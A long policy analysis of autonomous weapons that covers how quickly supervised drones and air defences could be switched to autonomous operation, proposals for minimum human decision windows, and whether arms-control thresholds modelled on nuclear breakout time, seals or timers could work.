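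The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left the directive's two reviews in place but put pressure on officials to complete such steps quickly. It calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to AI, as quoted in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. It also includes plans to use AI agents for tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

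Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to remove barriers to using counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete their review of a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must reuse earlier test results where they can, and may grant interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. For systems that have already passed their tests, the Pentagon aims to cut the time for an authority to operate "from months to days or weeks", according to its announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. On 10 November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth had since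 issued a corrected copy of the memo.

These goals are the only approval times measured in days that the Pentagon has made public for anything close to an autonomous weapon. They apply to counter-drone defences, not to converted attack drones, and many of those defences would probably be exempt from the senior reviews anyway. Still, the memo suggests how far the department could shorten a legal review if it chose to.

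The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters who saw the text found a statement that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The revision does not approve any weapon, but suitable doctrine is one of the things officials must check for before fielding one, so writing it in advance leaves less to do later.

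The offices that check AI projects may not be able to keep up. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its 10 positions. Short staffing could slow approvals or let projects through with less scrutiny.

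Suppliers can also refuse to take part. On 27 February the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or, until they were more reliable, for fully autonomous weapons. A US appeals court has upheld the blacklisting, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Such refusals would probably delay few conversions, since Horowitz considers large language models unsuitable for autonomous weapons and doubts the Pentagon was trying to use them that way.

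### Three switching times for one fleet

Operators and commanders also have to learn what the converted weapon can do and where it is likely to fail. According to the Belfer Center study, fielding may stall without detailed plans for using such weapons. The Army's October guidance would create autonomous units across several branches and expand robotics career fields, which is likely to take years. A military in a hurry could instead give its existing drone crews a short course and accept more mistakes.

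Installation is the easiest stage to calculate. In a hypothetical case, a military has 1,000 drones, the software already exists, and each of 20 crews needs 30 minutes to install it on a drone. The work would take 500 crew-hours, or 25 hours if all the crews worked without a break. Working one eight-hour shift a day, they would finish an hour into the fourth day.

Switching the whole fleet then takes 25 hours, but the first drones are ready after 30 minutes. A neighbour that fears a mass attack therefore has about a day, while one that fears a single strike on its leader's car has half an hour.

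Building a reliable fleet may take much longer. Suppose commanders want to be 95% confident that the software chooses a wrong target in fewer than 1% of attacks. They need 299 trials in a row without an error, because software with a 1% error rate would pass that many only about 5% of the time. At 30 trials a day, this takes 10 days. If they want fewer than one error in 1,000, they need 2,995 error-free trials, or about 100 days. A single error means more trials, and if the engineers change the software to fix it, the count arguably starts again.

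The next table uses the 1% standard. It assumes that no trial produces an error, that trials run alongside installation, and that approval and training add no time.

| Starting point | First drone | Whole fleet | Reliable fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software written and tested | 30 minutes | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Software written but not tested | 30 minutes | 25 hours | 10 days |
| Software needs 90 days to write | 90 days | 91 days | 100 days |

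Installation accounts for all of the time in the top row but only about 1% in the bottom row, where adding crews would hardly help. The drones could look the same in both cases, because the difference is whether the military had finished the other work before its leaders decided to switch.

Even the 25 hours could shrink if the drones accept updates over a network. The military may then not need installation crews, and the whole fleet could be ready almost as soon as the first drone. Fast updates are also good for safety, and the Pentagon's directive requires proof before fielding that engineers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. But building the same feature into a remotely controlled drone would make the drone easier to convert to autonomous operation.

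## How much time a human supervisor needs

A weapon can become autonomous in effect without a mode change or a conversion. Suppose the operator of a supervised gun has 20 seconds to stop each engagement, and a software update speeds up the gun and cuts that time to two seconds. The operator still has the same stop button, but if two seconds aren't enough to tell a hostile aircraft from a friendly one, the gun is in practice fully autonomous.

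A supervisor can approve a semi-autonomous weapon's target without having time to check the evidence. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik imagines a naval intelligence officer whose targeting system is 94% confident that a fast attack craft is closing on her carrier group. The officer has time to read the score, but not to check whether the radio signal behind it came from the boat in the satellite image. She approves the strike, so a human has formally chosen the target, but she has only accepted the system's score.

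### Air defence crews with seconds to decide

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied how people and machines interacted in accidents involving four of them. They argue that decades of automation have turned operators from controllers into monitors, with a role that is minimal but "impossibly complex". The operator of a Patriot system in automatic mode, for example, has only a few seconds to veto an engagement.

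An Iranian Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defence crews had heard several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. The Tor-M1 crew tried to get authorisation from their superiors but could not get through. They had about ten seconds to interpret what they saw. That figure comes at least partly from the Revolutionary Guards' account, and the Guards had an interest in making the decision look rushed.

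Nobody outside Iran seems to know which mode the Tor-M1 was in. Bode and Watts think the official story, that an operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, points to manual mode, because the two fly so differently that the software would not have confused them. If so, a human made the wrong decision. More time might have helped the crew notice that the aircraft had the speed and altitude of an airliner and was in a civilian corridor, but a working link to headquarters would probably have helped more.

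### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, as long as Congress received notice. Defences that cannot work with any delay would be exempt. ARI compares the arrangement with the notices Congress already receives about nuclear posture, cyber operations and covert action.

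In Viteznik's article, the five seconds would run from the machine's recommendation to the attack. They would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as vehicles and ships, unless the engagement was time-critical. Her examples of exempt weapons include Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down artillery shells. Commanders could require longer windows, for instance where many civilians live.

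ARI wants the rule to make semi-autonomous operation the norm, so that a military has to justify removing the human. A delay alone may not achieve this, because a weapon could indicate its target, count down five seconds and fire unless somebody objected. That would seem to satisfy the rule, but the weapon would be supervised rather than semi-autonomous, since the machine would have selected the target. Congress would have to require a human's approval as well as a delay.

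The exemption for incoming munitions creates a bigger problem. Patriot classified both the Tornado and the F-18 as missiles, and the Iranian crew reportedly mistook the airliner for one. If the exemption depends on how the crew or the computer identifies the target, the five-second rule would not have applied to any of these shootdowns. The Tornado accident is ARI's main example of why time matters, though ARI doesn't claim that five seconds would have saved the aircraft.

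### Where the number comes from

ARI argues that people need about three seconds to become even minimally aware of a situation. More time improves their understanding, but less so after about seven seconds. Five seconds is midway between the two. The evidence comes from research on drivers who take back control of automated cars, because ARI found little research on people supervising weapons.

The driving study ARI cites is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017). They recruited 34 people aged 20 to 31 at an engineering university. Each participant watched 24 animated clips, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, of traffic on a three-lane road seen from the driver's position. After the screen went black, the participant placed the four or six other cars on a map of the road and marked each as slower than, faster than or the same speed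 as their own. Two groups saw clips that ended identically but started at different points, so the researchers could separate the effect of extra time from the difficulty of the scene.

| Task | Effect of more viewing time |
|---|---|
| Putting cars in the right lane | No further improvement after 3 seconds |
| Getting the number of cars right | No significant difference between 7 and 20 seconds |
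| Putting cars at the right distance | No significant difference between 12 and 20 seconds |
| Judging relative speeds | Still improving between 12 and 20 seconds |

The study only loosely supports ARI's range. The three-second figure appears in both the lane result and a pilot test in which seven people pressed a key once they felt safe to take over. Three seconds was the minimum in the pilot test, and 12 seconds was generally enough. Neither result shows that awareness is impossible below three seconds.

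The researchers did not test five seconds either, and the gains between three and seven seconds were uneven. Participants barely improved at counting cars or judging their distance, with effect sizes of 0.11 and 0.16. (An effect size is the average gain divided by how much that gain varied between people.) Between three and 12 seconds, the effect sizes were 0.67 and 0.58. Scores for reproducing the overall layout improved noticeably by seven seconds, with an effect size of 0.56. So there is some evidence for a plateau near seven seconds, but it depends heavily on the task.

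Other experiments that Lu and colleagues summarise provide stronger support for a five-second minimum. In one, few drivers with two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. But in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, a simulator study that compared warnings of four, six, eight and 12 seconds, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Lu and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible, because the time a driver needs depends on how complex the traffic is.

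ARI also gives an upper bound of ten seconds, based on research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made combat identification significantly worse. An operator who watches a live picture for ten seconds has current positions, so the research, at least as ARI describes it, doesn't imply that ten seconds of thought would do harm.

### From cars to targets

Psychologists often divide situation awareness into three levels. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) gives the example of a military commander who first perceives which forces are in an area, then understands how they affect the mission, and finally predicts what they will do. Lu and colleagues say their experiment mostly tested perception, although judging speeds also involves some prediction. Participants did not have to work out which cars mattered.

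Targeting depends much more on the second level. An operator may see a truck within a second but need several minutes to find out whether it carries ammunition or refugees. Watching the same video for a few more seconds might not answer that question.

A weapon operator has some advantages over the people in the driving study, because the operator is trained and the display may already label each object. But the participants knew what the researchers would ask and had nothing to do except watch each clip. Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time drivers need in real automated cars. A Patriot operator who has watched a quiet screen for hours is probably less prepared than any of their participants.

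Puscas also draws on the car industry, for lessons about system design and controllability rather than a number of seconds. That seems the safer use of the car research. Five seconds might be enough to catch an obvious mistake, such as a target marker on a building the operator knows to be a hospital, but it looks too short for most judgements about unfamiliar targets on the ground.

### Deferring to the machine

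Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. ARI cites research that the bias grows stronger as time runs short, which is a good reason to set a minimum decision time. But extra time does not always remove the bias, as suggested by the case of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which had one minute to decide. Bode and Watts note that the person who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. In the years before the invasion, the Army had become so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it cut crew training.

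Puscas describes an "automation conundrum", in which operators pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, and so are less able to take over when it fails. For example, if a system made one wrong recommendation in every 1,000 and its operator spent five seconds on each recommendation, an error would come up about once every 83 minutes. By then the operator would have correctly agreed with the system 999 times, and few people would stay suspicious for that long.

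Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner. Puscas blames a confusing display and too much trust in Aegis. Bode and Watts say the crew trusted the system too little, because they disregarded correct instrument readings. If experts still disagree decades later about whether the crew trusted Aegis too much or too little, a rule that simply tells operators to be more sceptical is unlikely to work.

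Bode and Watts argue that operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around the target, and be able to question the system's choice. Puscas reports suggestions for keeping operators alert, such as having them search the display for particular objects, but one expert she interviewed thought the real answer was to give them meaningful work.

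ARI accepts that a supervisor needs more than time. Its second proposal would require suppliers to document an AI system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before they win a contract. This documentation might do more than the delay to help an operator recognise a bad recommendation, if it reaches the operator and not just the procurement office.

### Five seconds or ten

ARI claims that automatic and manual modes are no different in practice at ten seconds or less, but this is hard to reconcile with its own proposal for a five-second window. If an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds, five seconds would seem to guarantee only a nominal human decision.

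One could partly reconcile the two figures. ARI counts its ten seconds from detection to impact, which includes the computer's processing and the missile's flight. If processing took four seconds and flight took three, the operator would have three left, so a guaranteed five seconds after the recommendation would be an improvement. ARI doesn't make this argument. It calls five seconds the lower end of what makes human judgement possible, and Viteznik writes that a five-second minimum would not fix the problem but could "make a fix possible".

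A longer minimum of seven or 12 seconds would fit the driving evidence better. The extra few seconds should rarely matter, because the rule would exempt time-critical defences and commanders could waive it in other urgent cases. ARI could reply that a longer minimum would lead to more waivers, or that Congress is more likely to pass a short one, but these arguments, while reasonable, are political and have little to do with human cognition.

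### Losing speed to an enemy

Viteznik responds to the objection that a delay could give China or Russia an advantage if their weapons attack at machine speed. Her first reply is that American forces already live with delays, for example when a system lacks enough computing power near the front and its data arrive late. This reply is weak because a mandatory wait would add to those delays.

She also points out that Aegis and Patriot engage within seconds and still leave supervisors a window "in the low single-digit seconds", so a fast weapon can have a human supervisor. But a window of two or three seconds is shorter than the proposed floor and no longer than the minimum ARI says people need for basic awareness.

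The exemptions and waivers are a better answer, because a five-second delay matters much more in some cases than in others. A truck at 36 kilometres an hour moves 50 metres in that time, and a drone already following it can usually keep up. A missile flying at one kilometre a second covers five kilometres. ARI also quotes Scharre's argument that people can often keep authorising targets without much delay, since they do not have to steer the weapon.

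Attack drones that crash into their targets are harder to classify because they are both platforms and munitions. ARI's examples don't make clear whether shooting one down would require the five-second wait. The defenders of a base under attack by hundreds of them would presumably claim the exemption.

### Sixty targets a minute

Spending five seconds on each target may matter much more when there are many targets than when there is one. In a hypothetical case, an operator who spends five seconds on each target, one at a time, can make 12 decisions a minute. If the system recommends 60 targets a minute, the operator has one second for each.

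To keep five seconds of review per target, the military would need five operators working without pause, and more if the targets came in bursts. With one operator, the queue would grow by 48 targets a minute. After five minutes it would hold 240 targets, and the last would wait another 20 minutes for a decision. Many of those targets would have moved by then. Commanders would be under strong pressure to add operators, shorten the reviews or request a waiver.

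The military could also technically comply without doing any of these things. ARI's rule requires five seconds to pass between each recommendation and attack, but these periods can overlap. The system could wait five seconds before attacking each target while the lone operator looked at each for only one second. To prevent this, the law would have to guarantee each target five seconds of an operator's undivided attention.

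Approving targets in groups would reduce the number of decisions. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows an operator to select a specific group, so if the 60 targets were six formations of ten tanks, one operator would have ten seconds for each formation. The operator would still have one second per tank and could easily miss an ambulance among them.

### Bills before Congress

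Congress has considered bills on human control of weapons in 2026, but none appears to set a minimum number of seconds. ARI itself was less specific when it lobbied on the annual defence bill in June. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks for a human operator to approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of that bill would in effect ban lethal force by AI or autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The phrase comes from the Pentagon's directive, which does not define it. Putting it into law would stop the Pentagon from dropping the requirement on its own, but would not specify how long an operator must look at a target.

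The draft would also create a repository of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the entries included how long the operator had to respond, officials could eventually base a minimum time on data from weapons rather than cars.

congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a summary of another Senate bill, describes a requirement for human judgement with waivers and five-day notices to Congress. This resembles ARI's waiver system without its time limit.

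Four House members introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* on 16 July, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses, as quoted in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or", a supervised weapon with a very short decision window might comply. But the bill would also require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Radioing a scout to ask what is parked behind a building takes longer than five seconds, so this requirement could give people more time than ARI's proposal would.

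## Whether a switching-time threshold can be set

A longer decision window helps only while a human is supervising the weapon. To stop a military from removing the supervisor at short notice, states would need a different rule that sets a minimum time for switching to autonomous operation. Nuclear arms control is the obvious model, because inspectors have long planned their visits around how quickly a state could make a bomb.

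### How nuclear inspectors use time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It estimates the "conversion time" for each kind of material, which is how long a state would need to turn it into the finished metal parts of a bomb. It also has targets for how soon its inspectors should detect a diversion. The table below combines the estimates in the agency's 2022 safeguards glossary with the targets in the 2001 edition.

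| Material the state starts with | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

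The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built the factories it needs, practised with dummy components, and finished and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They also leave out the time it takes to move the material and assemble the weapon.

In 2001, the agency's principle was that detection should take roughly as long as making the bomb parts. By that standard, the monthly target is too slow for plutonium metal. A state that took the metal just after an inspection could have finished parts within ten days, almost three weeks before the inspectors came back. Even nuclear inspections do not guarantee a timely warning, so part of their value must be that they make diversion risky.

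### The year of warning in the Iran deal

Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and 12 months or more after it.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, the extra months came from limits on Iran's uranium stockpile, enrichment level and enrichment capacity. For ten years, Iran could use no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its main plant. For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67%. Its stockpile was capped at 300 kilograms for the same period, according to the association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. The deal also barred Iran from making highly enriched uranium,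 separated plutonium or uranium metal for 15 years, which kept Iran in the bottom row of the table.

The US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. American intelligence still put Iran's breakout time at about one year in January 2019, but by December 2020 it had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). Iran announced the end of the agreement on 18 October 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

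When the Iran nuclear deal began to fail, the year of warning it provided shrank gradually, because Iran had to run centrifuges and rebuild its uranium stockpile. If the delay had been a software setting, Iran could have removed it within hours.

### A rule for weapons

No published proposal for autonomous weapons appears to contain a rule that compares switching time with the time outsiders need to react. But one can be built from the nuclear model:

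*Switching time > inspection interval + confirmation time + response time*

The inspection interval is the longest gap between two checks of the same weapon. It counts in full because a military that wanted to cheat could start work the day the inspectors left. Confirmation time is how long the inspectors need to establish that they have found a switch or conversion rather than, say, an ordinary repair. These two periods add up to the detection time. Response time is how long other states then need to respond effectively, for example by imposing sanctions, moving their forces or strengthening their defences.

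If inspections are 90 days apart, confirmation takes 14 days and a response takes 30, the switching time has to exceed the total, 134 days. These figures are invented, and the next table applies the threshold to three invented cases.

| Change | Switching time | Against a threshold of 134 days |
|---|---|---|
| Mode change | 1 second | Too fast by a factor of about 11.6 million |
| Refit | 5 days | Too fast by a factor of about 27 |
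| Development programme | 365 days | Passes with 231 days to spare |

The mode change fails by a factor of about ten million, so adjusting the assumptions would make little difference. Although a sensor on the weapon's console could cut detection time almost to zero, other states would still have only one second to respond.

More frequent inspections might allow the refit to pass. If inspections are daily, confirmation takes one day and a response takes two, the threshold falls to four days, which a five-day refit exceeds. The Iran deal offers a precedent for daily visits, because it gave inspectors daily access on request to the enrichment plant at Fordow. But Fordow is a single site, and a large military may keep drones at hundreds of bases and move them at any time.

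Even the development programme passes only if outsiders can see some sign of it within the first 231 days, which leaves them the 134 days they need. If its engineers spent nine months writing software in an office and then began test flights, outsiders would have only about three months of visible activity. A threshold meant to provide warning should therefore be measured from the first step that outsiders could notice, which may come long after the decision to convert.

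The rule also assumes that inspectors notice a conversion on their first visit. The IAEA does not assume this for nuclear material, and designs its sampling to have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion in some cases and only 20% in others. If weapons inspectors had an independent 90% chance of noticing a conversion on each visit, they would miss one in ten after one visit and one in 100 after two. To be 99% sure of a warning, negotiators would have to count two intervals instead of one, which raises the threshold from 134 to 224 days.

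Inspectors need time to confirm an apparent violation because some alarms will be false, and governments that responded to each one with sanctions or troop movements would soon regret signing the agreement. The IAEA usually limits the probability of a false alarm to 5% or less in its statistical tests. If weapons inspectors had a 5% rate per visit and visited 200 bases four times a year, they would raise about 40 false alarms a year even if every state complied.

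### Where the comparison with uranium fails

A military that has autonomous software for one drone can copy it to a thousand others at almost no cost, whereas a state that wants ten nuclear bombs needs about ten times as much uranium as it needs for one. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to make a similar contrast between nuclear weapons, which need a lot of infrastructure, and AI, which is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. The contrast is a little less sharp for armed drones, because some would need new cameras or computers before they could run the software, but those parts are far easier to buy than enriched uranium.

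Inspectors also have no instrument that can show whether a drone's software will wait for a human to choose the target. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the same vehicle could work in either role, and only the control software would differ. By contrast, Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, of which a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

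Software is also easy to change back. Altmann argues that even if a military let inspectors read a drone's code, it could upload a different version soon after they left. It could also remove an autonomous program before they arrived. States can cheat nuclear inspectors in a similar way, and the IAEA lists borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection as one method. But moving several kilograms of plutonium unnoticed is much harder than copying a file.

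The switching time is also hard to work out. Experts can estimate breakout time from a state's centrifuges and uranium because they know how enrichment works, but no formula gives a drone's switching time from a list of its parts. Inspectors could ask a military to demonstrate a conversion, but the crew would have a strong incentive to work slowly.

Applying the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions to drones would make a threshold even harder to set. For uranium, the IAEA assumes that a state has already finished its factories, but the state must still process the metal, which is a substantial job. The equivalent assumption for a drone is that engineers have already written and tested the software, which is most of the work. Only installation remains, and that may take minutes. Under this assumption, few drones with a good camera and computer would pass any threshold longer than a day or two.

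Breakout time also relies on a natural unit, the material for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) disputes even this unit, arguing that material for a single bomb would have been of little use to Iran, which would have needed a test to prove its design. The test would have used up the material and revealed Iran's intentions without leaving it a weapon.

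Autonomous weapons don't have even a disputed unit. One drone may be enough to assassinate a president, while a thousand may not be enough to stop an armoured division. Negotiators could pick a number, such as 100, but it would be arbitrary. That threshold might not add much time either, since 20 crews who each needed half an hour per drone would switch 100 drones in two and a half hours.

Finally, targeting software, unlike 25 kilograms of uranium-235, is not equally useful in a desert and a forest, as the Project Maven episode suggests. So the same drone could have a switching time of an hour against a neighbour whose tanks it has filmed for years, but several months against a distant state. A single figure would be wrong for at least one of them, and the neighbour, which probably has more to fear, would get less warning.

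### Different thresholds for different weapons

The IAEA sets different targets for different materials, so an agreement could set different thresholds for different weapons. Nobody appears to have proposed this for autonomous weapons. The table below shows one possible set of classes.

| Weapon | What has to change | Could a threshold of months work? |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence with an automatic mode | A setting or an order | No |
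| Armed drone with a suitable camera and computer | Software | Not without limits on its hardware |
| Armed drone without them | Hardware and software | Perhaps |
| Weapon to hunt over wide areas, still in development | Years of engineering and testing | Yes, if outsiders can see the tests |

A threshold is most workable for weapons that are furthest from autonomous operation, and these may be the ones that other states would fear most. Gubrud and Altmann single out autonomous weapons designed to attack major weapon systems, perhaps in swarms, as particularly important militarily. A threshold that covered only these could still prevent a surprise attack on an enemy's air defences or missile launchers, although a military could disguise much of the testing as work on a supervised weapon.

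The classes would also need frequent revision. An army might fit its cheapest drones with better cameras to help their pilots. The drones would move up a row in the table, and their switching time might fall from months to days, even though no one had worked on autonomous targeting.

The Iran deal had a similar weakness, but its negotiators could foresee it. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, Iran's breakout time would have fallen to about 10 weeks from year 13 and to less than three weeks by year 16, even if Iran had obeyed every restriction. Nobody can draw up a comparable schedule for drones, because it would depend on how quickly cameras, computers and software improve.

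### Requiring a visible change

Instead of choosing a number, negotiators could require that a weapon be unable to become autonomous without a physical change that inspectors can see. Nobody appears to have proposed this rule for armed drones in general, but the Iran deal contains several precedents. Iran agreed to fill the openings of a reactor's core vessel with concrete, and to disable one line of centrifuges by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. For some research centrifuges, the deal required welded pipes that recombined the enriched and depleted uranium, so that Iran could test the machines without keeping what they produced.

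Altmann considers a simpler version, a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles. Inspectors could check for bomb bays, machine guns or mounting points under the wings without reading any software. He thinks this ban would be best for verification and international security, but that it is too late because around 40 countries already have armed drones.

A less drastic rule could require a sealed circuit in each drone that lets the weapon fire only while it is receiving a signal from a human operator. To make the drone autonomous, technicians would have to open it, break the seal and replace the circuit. If this took eight hours per drone, 20 crews working one eight-hour shift a day would need 50 working days to convert 1,000 drones. That is still well below 134 calendar days, and the first 20 drones would be ready by the end of the first day. But unlike a software update, the conversion would leave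 broken seals that inspectors could find.

The sealed circuit would have a serious military disadvantage, because an enemy could stop the drone from attacking by jamming its signal. A compromise might keep the warhead armed for up to 60 seconds after the last signal. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in that time, which is enough to reach a target that its pilot has already chosen. It might also be enough to find a different target nearby, but not to search a whole district.

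Militaries might reject even this compromise. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, supports regulation but accepts that it is difficult, partly because the military value of autonomy is hard to give up. The rule would also work badly if a state secretly built thousands of replacement circuits in advance, because inspectors would have to search warehouses for small electronic parts, which would be much harder than checking a concrete-filled reactor.

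### Building in a delay

Engineers could also build in a delay, such as a timer that keeps a weapon's autonomous mode locked for 72 hours after a commander requests it. No published proposal for autonomous weapons appears to include such a timer. The closest, from Gubrud and Altmann, would delay each shot rather than the switch to autonomous mode. They suggest that a defensive system should wait for a human decision when there is time for one, and fire automatically only when waiting longer would be unsafe.

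A timer is more like proposals to take nuclear missiles off alert. The US and Russia keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes. Advocates of "de-alerting" want to slow launches, for example by storing warheads separately, so that leaders have hours or days to find out whether a warning of attack is real.

Fujimoto and Benz retell an incident that shows why such a delay could matter. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the US had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, went against procedure and treated the warning as false. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. If a Soviet launch had taken a day, avoiding a nuclear war would have depended less on one man's intuition.

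A timer could give a government time to discover that a supposed drone attack was a radar fault before switching its own drones to autonomous operation. It could also stop a junior officer from making the switch without permission. Neither benefit requires foreign inspectors, so a cautious government could install timers without waiting for a treaty.

A timer is a much weaker arms control measure than storing warheads separately from their missiles. Separate storage creates an unavoidable delay because somebody has to move the warheads and attach them, whereas a programmer can delete a software timer. The owner could give another country a key needed to unlock autonomous mode, but it is hard to imagine a military letting a possible enemy decide when its weapons work.

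Critics of de-alerting argue that it could make a crisis more dangerous, because both sides would race to get their missiles ready and the winner might be tempted to strike first. Timers could have the same effect. A commander who expected only 24 hours' warning of an attack would start a 72-hour timer at the first sign of tension, or keep autonomous mode unlocked all year in case she needed it.

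Limiting how long the mode stays unlocked would help with the second problem. If it locked again after a week, for instance, commanders would have to keep renewing their requests, and political leaders could refuse each time. But this would do nothing to stop the race at the start of a crisis, so the main reason to use timers is to prevent accidents and unauthorised use.

### Arguments against any threshold

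The most practical objection is that a threshold would hinder defensive weapons. The Phalanx gun protects sailors because its crew can switch it to automatic mode as soon as missiles appear, and a 134-day delay would make that mode useless. The navy might respond by leaving the gun in automatic mode permanently, which would be worse for everyone.

Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences against incoming missiles and shells if they protect places or vehicles with people in them, work too fast for human reactions and remain under human supervision. They would not allow any weapon to attack people autonomously. Exempting these defences means accepting that nobody can prevent a fast switch from supervised to fully autonomous operation, because the crew of an exempt gun could walk away. That seems reasonable for a gun that can only hit things that come near it. It would be harder to justify for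 interceptor drones, which could fly into another country's airspace and attack its aircraft.

A threshold could also encourage militaries to build weapons that are always autonomous, because the rule applies only to switching and a weapon with no human-controlled mode never switches. An agreement would therefore have to ban or restrict fully autonomous operation as well. Supporters could reply that they always intended the threshold to protect such a ban, just as limits on centrifuges support a promise not to build nuclear weapons. This answers the objection, but it means states cannot treat a threshold as an easier alternative to a ban, as some might hope to.

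Even with a ban, states could cheat near the threshold. A state could declare that a drone takes 135 days to convert after secretly writing the software that accounts for 130 of those days, leaving only five days of work. Gubrud and Altmann warn of a "significant risk" that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons they declared to be under human control. They propose checking after an attack whether a human ordered it, which does not depend on switching time.

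A large margin would make this kind of cheating less useful. If negotiators needed 134 days of warning, they could require a year, and a state would then have to hide more than 231 days of work to leave others with too little warning. But the margin helps only if most of the work is hard to hide. That is probably true of assembling and flying a new swarm, but not of writing software in an ordinary office.

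Fujimoto and Benz see a warning in the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have never agreed on a formal verification system despite decades of talks. They attribute this to factors including the spread of research skills, the number of private companies involved and the difficulty of telling civilian from military work. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. If they are right, a threshold might be little more than a promise that other states cannot check.

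Such a promise could still have some value. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has compliance measures. But an army gives up little by not blinding its enemies, whereas autonomous drones might decide a battle, so states would be much more tempted to break an unverified threshold than those bans, especially once a war had started.

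Secrecy is also a problem. To prove that a drone takes months to convert, its owner might have to show inspectors its circuits, and an enemy could use the same information to jam it. Fujimoto and Benz cite the more general argument that openness can create instability by revealing weaknesses to an adversary. A rule based on seals would expose less than one based on measured switching times, since inspectors would only have to check that nobody had opened the drone. They would still need to verify at least once that the circuit under the seal did what its owner claimed.

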